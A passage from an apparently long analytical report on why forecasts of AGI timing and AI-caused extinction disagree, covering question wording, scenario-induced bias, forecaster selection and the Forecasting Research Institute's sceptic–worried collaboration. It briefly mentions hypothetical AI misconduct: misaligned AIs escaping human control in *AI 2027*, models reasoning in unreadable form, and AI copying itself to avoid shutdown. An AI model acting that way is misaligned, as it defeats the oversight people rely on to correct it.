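The last date is the least reliable, because it depends on spreading a quarter of the probability evenly between 2065 and 2100. The middle date moves LEAP's median seven years further from *AI 2027*.

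Multiplying group medians can also mislead. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI this century at 50%, 80% and 100%, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes this century, at 50%, 30% and 70%, respectively. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. To find the panel's median chance of AGI by 2050, one would have to multiply each expert's two numbers first, which gives 25%, 24% and 70%, with a median of 25%.

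### Years, probabilities and odds

Even with the same target and assumptions, the form of a question can change the answer by more than a decade. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. They gave the other half fixed intervals, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and asked for the probability at each. The date for a 50% chance was 2040 (17 years away) in the group that named years and 2057 (34 years away) in the group that named probabilities.

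The organisers had seen the same effect in their earlier surveys. They don't know which form of the question gives more accurate answers, so they weight the two equally. The familiar 2047 date is therefore a compromise between two quite different answers. Even the later answer was less than 37 years away, the figure in the combined 2022 forecast, so the shift toward earlier dates doesn't depend on how the organisers combine the two.

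LEAP's organisers also give panellists probabilities and ask for the matching years, the form of question that produced earlier dates in Grace and colleagues' survey. If that effect carries over, asking for the chance of AGI by 2040 and by 2060 would have produced a median later than 2050. The 2022 tournament shows a difference in the same direction. Its superforecasters gave 2060 as the year for a system that passes four tests. They also gave the chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050, and by 2100, that AGI exists, and a straight line between those answers reaches 50% at about 2077. But the two questions concern different events, so their form may explain only part of the difference.

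The form of the question can even affect whether people seem to have changed their minds. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compares the answers of 49 researchers who took part in surveys in both 2016 and 2019. Their predicted date for HLMI appeared to move from 2062 to 2076. The change was statistically significant when the question gave fixed years (p = 0.03) but not when it gave fixed probabilities (p = 0.86). With so few people, the second result doesn't prove that nothing changed, but the apparent 14-year delay is only weak evidence that these researchers had become more sceptical.

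Wording had a far larger effect in the public survey that asked about extinction in both percentages and odds. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, it showed members of the same sample ten examples of probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in a "1-in-X" chance. The median answer was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. That is a third of the chance that a random newborn will become president of the United States, which was listed among the examples as 1 in 10 million.

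The follow-up introduced both the odds format and a set of tiny probabilities for comparison. One reader suggested testing these changes separately, with one version that gives the lightning example as a percentage and another that uses odds with more common events, such as rolling a five. Until someone does this, the result shows that the public's answers are unstable, but not which change mattered more.

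The effect of the odds format also doesn't help reconcile the superforecasters with *AI 2027*. Their 0.38% came from a question that asked for a percentage. If the odds format lowered their answers too, they would be even further from writers who thought the deadly ending was more plausible.

### A forecast of a vote

One of LEAP's first questions came close to asking how likely a future like *AI 2027* was. The organisers first reported the result, 23% for "rapid" progress by 2030, as a probability, but it was a predicted share of the panel's votes. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal shows why the difference matters.

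A footnote in the original report added a third version, the probability that the panel as a whole would choose "rapid". One person can have different answers to all three. In titotal's example, someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance. They think the panel would mostly choose "rapid" with 90% probability if progress had been rapid, and with 20% probability if it hadn't. The chance that "rapid" wins the vote is then

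0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 36%

For the share of votes, suppose that 86% of the panel would choose "rapid" after rapid progress and 20% would choose it otherwise. The average share is

0.23 × 0.86 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 35%

LEAP scores this question by squared error, so the best answer is 35%. If it used absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the likelier of the two cases. A panellist who followed the instructions perfectly would not report their actual belief of 23% under either rule.

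titotal doubts that many people worked this out in the middle of a long survey. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress, with no reminder at the end of what panellists were supposed to estimate. One superforecaster who took part later admitted to having misread it. The correction fixed the description of the result, but nobody can tell which question each panellist was answering, so the 23% can't serve as LEAP's odds of rapid progress.

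The organisers asked about votes because anyone can count the panel's answers in 2030 and reward those who predicted them, even if people disagree about whether progress was rapid. Ezra Karger also argued that the mistake had no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which had other support. titotal accepted that it didn't invalidate the rest of the report, but wanted the organisers to ask directly for the probability of rapid progress and then add questions they could score. That would have taken the panellists little extra time and given readers the probability they were looking for.

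Yarrow Bouchard, who first spotted the mistake, also objected to the three descriptions. Even the "slow" one had household robots making coffee and loading dishwashers in some homes by the end of 2030. At the time, Metaculus forecasters didn't expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032, although their criteria were more detailed. Panellists who expected less progress than the "slow" description had no slower option to choose. Bouchard also worried that starting so high would make faster progress seem more normal.

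LEAP's 2026 question about AGI also depends on the panel's opinion, but it asks for the probability that a majority will agree, so there is no confusion between a probability and a share of votes. The experts' 80% still partly reflects their guesses about how readily their colleagues will recognise AGI.

### What definitions leave unexplained

In their 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues conclude that differing definitions explain only some of the disagreement about AGI, since even coworkers with similar training often disagree about dates and risks. They base this judgement on a broad reading of the field and don't measure how much of the disagreement definitions cause.

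Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the review's text. The researchers supplied the outlines, checked the facts and citations, and revised the drafts many times. The recurring errors they caught included references to papers that didn't exist and passages that confused distinct concepts.

At least one confusion about definitions remains. The review reports the 69-year gap between HLMI and FAOL using an older definition of HLMI, under which machines can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Grace and colleagues asked when machines could do *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers. The review also says FAOL requires economic deployment, which the survey told respondents to ignore. These errors make the two targets seem further apart than they were, so differences in definition appear to explain more of the gap than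 they do.

Correcting it strengthens the review's conclusion that something else also contributes to the disagreement. More directly, forecasters disagree even when they answer the same question. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts forecast when an AI system defined by the same four tests would arrive, and their medians were 14 years apart. Kokotajlo and Lifland share a definition of the Automated Coder and work on the same model, but in spring 2026 their medians for its arrival still differed by two years.

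## Does a story make an outcome seem too likely, or a forecast make it seem too unlikely?

Two people who agree on definitions and assumptions may still give different odds because one has read a detailed story and the other a one-line question. A detailed account of how something could happen tends to make it seem more likely, even though each added detail also has to come true. A bare question can make an event seem too unlikely, because people overlook some of the ways it could happen. Psychologists have tested both effects, though nearly always on subjects other than AI.

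### How detail makes an event seem likelier

In July 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman surveyed 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The combination can't be more likely than the suspension alone, since it also requires an invasion. Yet the average estimate was 0.47% for the combination and 0.14% for the suspension alone.

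Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when people judge a combination of events to be more likely than one of its parts. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely a diplomatic break would be *if* there were an invasion than to judge how likely both are. The first probability is higher, and it raises their estimate of the second.

Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. Perhaps the mention of Poland reminded some of them of a danger that the others had forgotten, in which case the group with the shorter question underestimated the probability. The experiment shows that at least one group's average was wrong, but not which one.

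This defence is weaker for another of their questions, because the respondents saw both statements. Of 115 students, 58% thought it more likely that a randomly chosen man had had a heart attack *and* was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When the combined statement paired one man's heart attack with a different man's age, the share fell to 29%. The link between the two facts seems to cause much of the error, since age helps to explain a heart attack, much as an invasion would explain a diplomatic break.

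A scenario contains many such links. Suppose it has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. Every step is a fairly safe bet, but the chance of all ten is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

or 11%. The condition on the earlier steps matters. If someone judges each step separately and gives each 80%, the chance of all ten could be anywhere from zero to 80%, depending on how far the same causes lie behind them.

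The calculation also counts against the story's outcome only if the outcome needs all ten steps. If it needs only three, its chance is at least 51%. The killing in *AI 2027* requires AIs that are misaligned, that people fail to stop, and that end up running nearly everything. It doesn't require Chinese spies to steal a file in 25 pieces or, in Lifland's view, the AIs to have the particular goals they have in the story. A critic should multiply only the chances of the steps that the killing requires.

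In *Burdensome Details*, Eliezer Yudkowsky recommends asking where each detail in a futurist's story came from, as in "how do you know it will be China?" This is good advice for readers, who may not notice when a detail makes the story more convincing without making it more likely. The *AI 2027* team chose to write a scenario partly for its effect on readers. Lifland told Filan that a scenario feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. That feeling may help people take seriously a real danger they had neglected, but it would be just as strong if the danger were imaginary.

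### Listing the ways something can happen

People also raise their estimates when a description lists the forms an event can take. Tversky and Koehler call this listing "unpacking" in *Support Theory* (1994). In one experiment, some participants put the chance that an American death is due to natural causes at 58%. Others gave separate estimates for cancer (18%), heart attack (22%) and other natural causes (33%), which add up to 73%. Natural causes account for about nine in ten American deaths, so the higher total was more accurate.

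The same effect can also make estimates less accurate. Tversky and Koehler asked 196 Stanford students what percentage of American married couples had a given number of children, with the number set by the last digit of each student's telephone number. The average answers for zero to nine children added up to 199%, though the true total can't exceed 100%. Expertise doesn't reliably prevent this kind of error. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues found in *Probability Judgment in Medicine* that physicians who read short descriptions of patients gave too little weight to possibilities that nobody had named.

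(Unpacking doesn't always raise an estimate. If the listed examples are unusual ones, people may judge the event *less* likely.)

A tournament question about extinction from AI doesn't describe how the extinction would happen, while *AI 2027* describes one way in detail. Unpacking is a reason to expect a higher probability from someone who has just read the scenario, but it doesn't suggest that the higher probability is wrong.

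### Experts who imagined too much

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose later research identified the superforecasters, had experts work through scenarios for his book *Expert Political Judgment*. In one exercise, held around the time of a referendum on independence for Quebec, he asked them about the possible break-up of Canada. According to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the experts first gave probabilities for the basic outcomes, and these added up to 100%. Tetlock then divided the outcomes into many smaller scenarios, with different election and referendum results, economic conditions and levels of acrimony, and asked for the probability of each. The new probabilities added up to 158% on average.

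The effect was strongest among "foxes", Tetlock's name for experts who combine many ideas and doubt grand theories. Their probabilities added up to 209%. Foxes are normally more accurate than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, but the hedgehogs dismissed most of the strange possibilities, so their totals stayed lower. According to Econlib (2006), the foxes most affected were specialists in the subject, and the experts raised their probabilities for events that then didn't happen. Tetlock ran a similar exercise on the Japanese economy.

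Scaling the numbers back to 100% doesn't remove the distortion. Suppose an expert starts with a 20% chance that Canada breaks up and an 80% chance that it stays together. After the exercise, the routes to a break-up add up to 80% and the routes to staying together add up to 120%. Halving both figures brings the total back to 100%, but the chance of a break-up has doubled to 40%. Collins reports that foxes who made this kind of correction ended up only as accurate as the hedgehogs.

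Probabilities that add up to 158% instead of 100% are a mistake whatever happens to Canada. The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence, because it depends on how a few events turned out. Quebec voted to stay by about one percentage point in 1995, and if it had voted to leave, what the foxes imagined might have seemed like foresight. Still, open-minded specialists are the kind of people who write careful AI scenarios, and Tetlock's results suggest they should be wary of the odds they give after months of working on one.

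### The surprises that a sensible story leaves out

Writers who try to avoid far-fetched details risk a different error. With Lifland's 3% monthly chance of something very strange, the chance of at least one such event over three years is

1 − 0.97³⁶ ≈ 0.67

or 67%, and the average number of them is slightly more than one. In a story without any, each month is believable, but the three quiet years together have only a 33% chance.

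Some strange event will probably happen within the three years, but if there are 20 equally likely kinds, any one of them has only about a 5% chance. To reflect this, the writer has to include a specific event that probably won't happen, which makes the story more realistic overall but less likely to come true as written. This is why Lifland thinks *AI 2027* may have been too normal.

Unlikely events could slow AI down as well as speed it up or make it more dangerous. The Centre for Future Generations considered a global recession, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan and a public backlash against AI, any of which could slow AI down, but left all three out of the nine questions it used to build its scenarios. If ten independent events could each delay AI by several years, and each had a 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Someone who ignores all ten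 because each is unlikely will expect AI too early.

The same arithmetic applies to catastrophe. Ten independent routes to disaster, each with a 5% chance, would also give a 40% chance of disaster, though no single route would make a convincing story. Tversky and Kahneman warned that judging probabilities by means of scenarios favours outcomes that follow from a chain of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, and neglects outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as a careful plan failing. A story about AI can therefore make the route it describes seem too likely and the general outcome seem too unlikely.

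A long list of possible routes to disaster isn't enough to establish a high risk, because the routes often depend on the same premise. If all ten routes on a list require AI to escape human control, and that has a 2% chance, their combined probability can't be more than 2%.

### When no past event is a close match

Base rates are the usual protection against a persuasive story, and they would have helped Tetlock's experts. Collins notes that the experts were less accurate than simple formulas that projected the recent past forward. But Tetlock's questions were about things like elections and economic growth, which have many precedents. Nobody has built AGI, so forecasters have to decide what counts as a similar case.

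A rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how much depends on this choice. If something has failed to happen for *n* years, the rule puts the chance that it happens within the next *m* years at

m / (n + m + 1)

AI research began in 1956, 70 years ago. Counting from then, the chance of AGI in the 24 years to 2050 is 24 / 95, or about 25%. Counting from the beginning of farming, roughly 10,000 years ago, it is 24 / 10,025, or about 0.24%. The first starting point seems more sensible, since nobody was trying to build AGI for most of those 10,000 years. But choosing it requires a judgment about what causes technological progress, which we can't get from the record of past failures.

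Forecasters face the same kind of choice when they extrapolate trends in technology. Fisher and Severini describe how the American historian Henry Adams used the growth of coal production to predict that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that each individual technology eventually levels off, but argues that its successors keep overall progress accelerating. A forecaster will therefore expect AI to level off if they compare it with individual technologies, but may expect it to speed up if they compare it with technology as a whole.

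The Centre for Future Generations argues that historical analogies are of limited use here because AI can contribute to its own development. That is a good reason to give base rates less weight, but it isn't evidence for any particular date, and a forecaster who abandons base rates still needs another basis for the forecast.

Superforecasters' past accuracy is also weak evidence about whether they can tell a 0.1% risk from a 3% risk several decades ahead. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes the 2011 to 2015 contest in which they earned their reputation. Most of its questions concerned geopolitical events more than a month but less than a year away, and the organisers chose questions for which a reasonable probability would be between 10% and 90%.

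Ordinary scoring would take a long time to reveal that a forecaster underestimates rare events. Suppose one forecaster says 0% for events that each have a 3% chance, and another correctly says 3%. A common scoring rule penalizes each forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome. Under this rule, the first forecaster's average penalty is 0.0300 and the second's is 0.0291. It would take around 500 independent questions to distinguish a gap this small clearly from luck, so a forecaster can neglect rare events for years and keep an excellent record.

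One rare event can then change the ranking. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) examined long-range forecasts on subjects such as national borders and calculated how the experts would have done if history had gone differently. The experts' advantage would have grown if Iran had acquired a nuclear bomb before 2022, and disappeared if there had been a nuclear war before then.

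### Scenarios for the questions, forecasters for the odds

Scenario planners traditionally hold that people can judge only whether a future is plausible, while forecasters think they can estimate its probability. New America's *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), a *Foreign Affairs* article by Tetlock and J. Peter Scoblic, proposes combining the two methods. Planners would write several different futures and look for early events that would suggest which one was coming, and forecasters would estimate the chances of those events. Tetlock and Scoblic's *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking* (2021) argues that scenarios help people notice possibilities, while probabilities help them decide which to prepare for. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) presents the combination as a way for governments and businesses to avoid being surprised by rare events without treating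 them all as equally urgent.

For AI, the early event might be a leading company letting its models reason in numbers that people can't read, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*. Suppose someone gives a future like that one a 20% chance. They think the company would take this step with 80% probability if the future were on its way, and with 30% probability otherwise. If the company takes the step, the chance of the future rises to

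(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.40

and if it doesn't by the agreed date, the chance falls to about 7%. Someone who merely found the story plausible would have no way of knowing how far to change their mind.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), an American think tank, tried to put the idea into practice. Its *Future Indices* describes Foretell, a pilot project in which a crowd answered precise, near-term questions connected to larger scenarios about technology and security. The project used smaller questions because a large one, such as whether AI will destabilise the world, is too vague to score.

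This works only if the smaller questions distinguish between the futures people disagree about. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, one of the best such questions would have closed only about 5% of the gap. Finding informative questions about AI risk may be harder than finding good forecasters to answer them.

There is little direct evidence that combining scenarios with forecasts improves accuracy. The contest that identified the superforecasters included a related experiment. Collins's *25 Better forecasting* explains that forecasters received less than an hour of training a year, either in probability or in developing scenarios. In the scenario training, they were taught to examine their assumptions, consider the best and worst cases, and make sure that their probabilities added up to 100%. Collins calls the programme a rare example of training against bias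 that improved people's judgment. However, those forecasters came up with the alternatives themselves. A test of Tetlock and Scoblic's proposal would give some forecasters scenarios written by other people, give the rest only the questions, and compare their scores. Nobody appears to have run such a test for AI.

Such projects risk repeating the result of Tetlock's Canadian exercise, which also combined scenarios with probabilities and made his best forecasters worse. Unlike that exercise, the proposal has one group imagine the futures and another estimate the odds, which might prevent inflated probabilities. The estimates could still be inflated if the scenario's details get into the questions, as the invasion of Poland did in Istanbul. Organisers could reduce this risk by also asking a separate group of forecasters how likely the outcome is "by any route".

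In a 2015 discussion published by Edge, Tetlock recommended imagining alternatives to help people remember how uncertain they were before they knew what happened. He also compared good forecasting to riding a bicycle, because in both, overcorrecting one error leads to the opposite one.

### How much of the gap could this explain?

The effects in these experiments are mostly modest:

| Subject | Broad or initial estimate | Detailed estimate | Ratio |
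|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet diplomatic break, with or without an invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% | 3.4 |
| 30% fall in American oil use, with or without a sharp price rise | 0.22% | 0.36% | 1.6 |
| Flood that drowns over 1,000 people in North America, or one caused by a Californian earthquake | 2.2% | 3.1% | 1.4 |
| Death from natural causes, whole or in parts | 58% | 73% | 1.3 |
| Canada's future, all experts' total | 100% | 158% | 1.6 |
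| Canada's future, foxes' total | 100% | 209% | 2.1 |

Multiplying the superforecasters' 0.38% by the largest ratio, 3.4, raises their chance of extinction from AI by 2100 to about 1.3%. AI experts in the same tournament gave 3%, more than twice as much, without any story to inflate their answers. Raising 0.38% to 20% would take a factor of more than 50.

These ratios are only a rough guide to how much a scenario about AI can change a reader's estimate. The first three come from adding a single cause to a one-sentence question, whereas *AI 2027* takes hours to read. The largest effect was on a very small probability, and people's estimates of small probabilities are unstable. In the public survey on extinction, changing the format and examples moved the median by a factor of about 600,000. A long story could well affect a reader who has never thought about AI more than the mention of an invasion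 of Poland affected professional analysts.

This effect is less likely to explain the beliefs behind *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's 2027 date came before the story, and both he and Lifland moved their dates later while they were working on it or soon afterwards. Writing it may still have made them more confident about the deadly ending, but nobody recorded their odds before and after. Researchers could easily test the effect on readers by asking them for the chance of extinction from AI, giving some of them *AI 2027* and others an equally vivid story in which progress stalls, and then asking again. If each group's estimates moved toward the story it had read, the size of the shift would help measure how much of a scenario's effect comes from the storytelling.

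## How much depends on who is asked?

Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote *AI 2027* together and use the same model, but in April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. Neither the story nor the equations can explain that difference. Groups with less in common can disagree much more. At the end of the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the worried side's median estimate of the risk of catastrophe was still more than 150 times the sceptics'.

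### Three forecasters, one model

In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these dates for the Automated Coder:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

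They agree about how soon it could happen, since their 10% dates are five months apart. But their 90% dates are 40 years apart, so they hardly agree at all about how long it could take.

The gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts is hard to trace to any one input. In April, Kokotajlo thought METR's time horizons were doubling every 4 months, and Lifland thought every 4.5. In a simple extrapolation, that difference would lengthen a 27-month wait to about 30 months, but their medians were two years apart. The rest of the gap must come from other inputs, such as the time horizon an Automated Coder needs, and from the adjustments each makes by hand. The forecasting company FutureSearch, which co-wrote the original timelines forecast in 2025, expected a much longer wait.

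A single forecaster's date can also change a lot. Lifland's median moved from early 2032 at the start of 2026 to January 2030 by August, a shift about as large as the gap between him and Kokotajlo. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's April update, one commenter said their views fell between the two men's, then checked the numbers and found they were close to Lifland's on both main milestones. "My views aren't that stable on reflection", the commenter added. So a gap of a few months between two people may mean very little.

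By November the forecasters had moved closer together. After METR's investigation of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and their estimates of the chance of TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. Others who read the same evidence were less convinced. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier post, but on reflection was less comfortable with them in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), and thought people were changing their minds too quickly. Mowshowitz also worried about some overreaction, but thought many people should have changed their minds months earlier.

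### One forecaster, several methods

In August, Kokotajlo's three ways of estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive (time horizons, coding uplift and revenue) gave almost the same date. So in this small team, the date differed by two years between people but hardly at all between methods.

That could mean the methods are sound, or it could mean that Kokotajlo's inputs reflect a date he already believed in, even though he didn't work out what they implied. Someone who expects automated coding within two years probably also thinks that AI already helps programmers a lot and that this help is growing quickly, so these guesses will fit together without anyone deliberately adjusting them.

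Forecasters also borrow from one another. Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time for uplift was partly a concession to Lifland and Greenblatt. With the three and a half months that the staff surveys suggested, the simple uplift model would have taken

4.2 × 3.5 months ≈ 15 months

instead of 21. The deference moved that result half a year closer to Lifland's, so the published dates probably understate how differently the two of them read the evidence.

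The agreement between the routes also didn't prevent a large surprise. In August, Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up by November as large as the one Lifland and colleagues later inferred from METR's report. METR's estimate may be too high, or something unlikely may have happened. Still, a better test would have three people each choose the inputs for one route (time horizons, uplift or revenue) without seeing the others' results.

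### Two attempts at persuasion

Everyone in the AI Futures Project expects AI to transform the world, so comparing its members can't show how much informed people can disagree. The 2022 tournament had a much wider range of participants, but after four months of argument, the AI experts and the superforecasters were hardly any closer on extinction. The two groups often agreed about the near future of AI but disagreed about what it would lead to.

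Several critics blamed the way the tournament worked. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, collects some of their complaints. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never encountered the arguments for extinction and couldn't absorb them while working on a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted that he was unprepared to argue that AI was underrated, because he had mostly forgotten that some smart people thought it was hype. Another participant, Damien Laird, saw discussion decline over the months.

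The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, which it wrote up in 2024. It used fewer participants and gave them much more help. The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and explained their reasons well. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, and the organisers expected them to put the chance above 10%. The search for this second group began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

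The sceptics read a series of essays by Karnofsky and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British research agency. Every two weeks each participant had a call with someone from the other side, and both had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

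| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% | 2.4–55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001–2% |

The arguments contributed little even to this slight convergence. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited how governments and the public reacted to AI after GPT-4's release. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one changed a forecast to correct a typo. The sceptics' mean forecast fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so it isn't clear that they moved toward the worried group.

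The organisers chose these participants because they disagreed, so the gap between 0.12% and 20% doesn't show how common either view is. But the critics' explanation was at best incomplete, because the participants kept their positions even with time, expert help and a format designed to help them understand each other.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain much either. In a survey at the end, each side could list most of the other's best arguments. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the sceptics' version of the worried case left out the worried group's first argument, that humanity needs many things to go right to *avoid* extinction. The sceptics' own first argument was that many things would have to go wrong for extinction to happen. Both groups reasoned about chains of events, but they disagreed about which outcome required the long chain, so this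 reasoning pushed them in opposite directions.

### Questions that might have changed their minds

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, which are questions whose answers might change someone's view. They turned 33 into quick forecasts of about ten minutes each and four into forecasts that took about an hour. For each question, participants estimated the chance of a "yes" and how likely a catastrophe would then be. From these answers the organisers calculated the risk after a "no". Here are the medians for four of the questions, all about events by 2030:

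| Event | Chance: worried | Chance: sceptics | Worried group's risk if yes / if no | Sceptics' risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.10% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their views on AI risk | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Superforecasters change their views on AI risk | 30% | 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
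| War between major powers | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.20% / 0.12% |

(The numbers in a row may come from different people, so they needn't fit together exactly.)

The METR question did the most to bring the two sides together. A "yes" would make the typical sceptic about ten times as worried, but the sceptics thought that answer unlikely. Both groups thought a "no" more likely, and it would make the worried group only slightly less worried. For the median pair of one sceptic and one worried participant, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to shrink the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a 5% reduction that makes this one of the project's best cruxes.

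There is a mathematical reason why no question could have done much for the sceptics. Suppose a sceptic's risk is 0.1%. If they gave a 10% chance to learning something by 2030 that would raise it to 1%, those futures alone would account for

0.10 × 1% = 0.1%

which is their entire present estimate. So a consistent sceptic has to expect to remain a sceptic. A big surprise could still change their mind, but they can't think such a surprise is likely.

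Each group's most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether its own peers would change their minds. If respected alignment researchers became less worried, the worried group's risk estimate would fall to 6%, while the sceptics' wouldn't change. Rosenberg and colleagues think the main reason is probably that people expect their peers to change their minds only for good reasons, rather than a wish to fit in. That is sensible for each individual, but it means the two sides can see the same event and wait for different people to interpret it.

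By contrast, some popular topics were useless as cruxes. In both groups, the median person's view did not depend on whether the American economy would grow by more than 4% a year on average through 2030, or on whether AI would write best-selling apps by itself.

Temperament may also have mattered. The sceptics spent longer on each question, met more deadlines and kept in closer touch by email, so the Forecasting Research Institute wondered whether they were more conscientious. The evidence for this is weak, because each group had only 11 people and the sceptics had extra reading. Even if they were more conscientious, that wouldn't explain why conscientious people should find extinction less likely.

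### The next thousand years

Both sides thought it likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance and the median worried participant 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

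The two groups had quite similar fears about the next thousand years. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes. These included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in human well-being to below 4 out of 10.

This question covers a much longer period than the original one and includes milder disasters. The longer period probably matters more, because the gap was still wide when the organisers kept the 2100 deadline but asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity (the medians were 32% and 1%). Many sceptics, then, think that AI is unsafe (one remarked that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk") but that the danger will take centuries to arrive.

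The sceptics expect slower change and generally see the world as more resilient, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*. Anyone who held these beliefs would presumably make the same forecasts, but people with similar beliefs also tend to end up in the same groups.

### Who ends up answering

People who think AI might kill everyone have a strong reason to work on AI safety that people who find the idea absurd lack. High estimates among AI safety researchers therefore partly reflect who chooses the field, and not only what they learn there. Superforecasters, by contrast, earned their title by predicting events over months, which may favour people who expect the world to go on much as before.

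One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that AI safety researchers also have a stronger temptation to be biased, because they are among the most important people in history if they are right, while a superforecaster loses little by raising an estimate to 2% or 3%. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds signs of pessimism among people who give high risks of catastrophe and favours the superforecasters' estimates, though it calls the evidence on track records limited. Another reader defended the worried group's long theoretical arguments on the grounds that anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain how it would happen, while a sceptic can just point out that it never has.

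People also select themselves when an invitation arrives. Murphy and colleagues published unusually good data on this for LEAP. Of the 1,640 industry specialists on the organisers' full list, 57 took part, or 3.5%. Among policy specialists it was 96 of 881, or 11%. Staff of the top AI companies made up 18% of the people first invited but only 8% of those who answered the first survey. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money and effort into reducing AI risk, made up 14% of invitees and 28% of respondents. (The organisers counted anyone who works on AI safety as having such ties.)

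To correct for having too many effective altruists and too few company staff, the organisers gave less weight to the first group and more to the second. The main results barely changed, which is good evidence that the surplus of effective altruists didn't drive them. It is weaker evidence that the shortage of company staff didn't matter, because doubling the weight of each employee who replied makes up for the missing ones only if both think alike. The busiest researchers, who may have seen the most advanced models, could be the least likely to fill in a 44-minute survey.

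Older surveys had similar problems. According to Murphy and colleagues, the AI researchers who answered the 2016 survey had spent less time in the field and had fewer citations than those who didn't, and such researchers were more optimistic about when human-level AI would arrive. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported that survey's results, found a far larger gap between its Asian and North American respondents' forecasts than between its overall median and a rival survey's. Two-thirds of the experts in LEAP's first survey lived in North America, so a panel with more Asian members might well give different dates.

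AI companies raise capital on the promise of rapid progress, which is a reason to be suspicious of their forecasts. In 2025, the leaders of the top companies were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, while most of LEAP's panel expected it later. But LEAP's industry members don't stand out from the panel's other professions, which suggests that working in the industry isn't enough to produce such early dates.

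That counts against a general industry bias, but executives may still be biased, since they have more at stake than an ordinary engineer. They may also know more. In April the AI Futures Project reported that some company researchers it respected expected automated AI research even sooner than it did. The project gave their view a little weight, because if nobody inside the companies had expected the technology soon, that would have been good evidence of a longer wait. Outsiders can't easily tell whether insiders' forecasts reflect what they know or what they want investors to believe.

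### Experts and superforecasters in 2026

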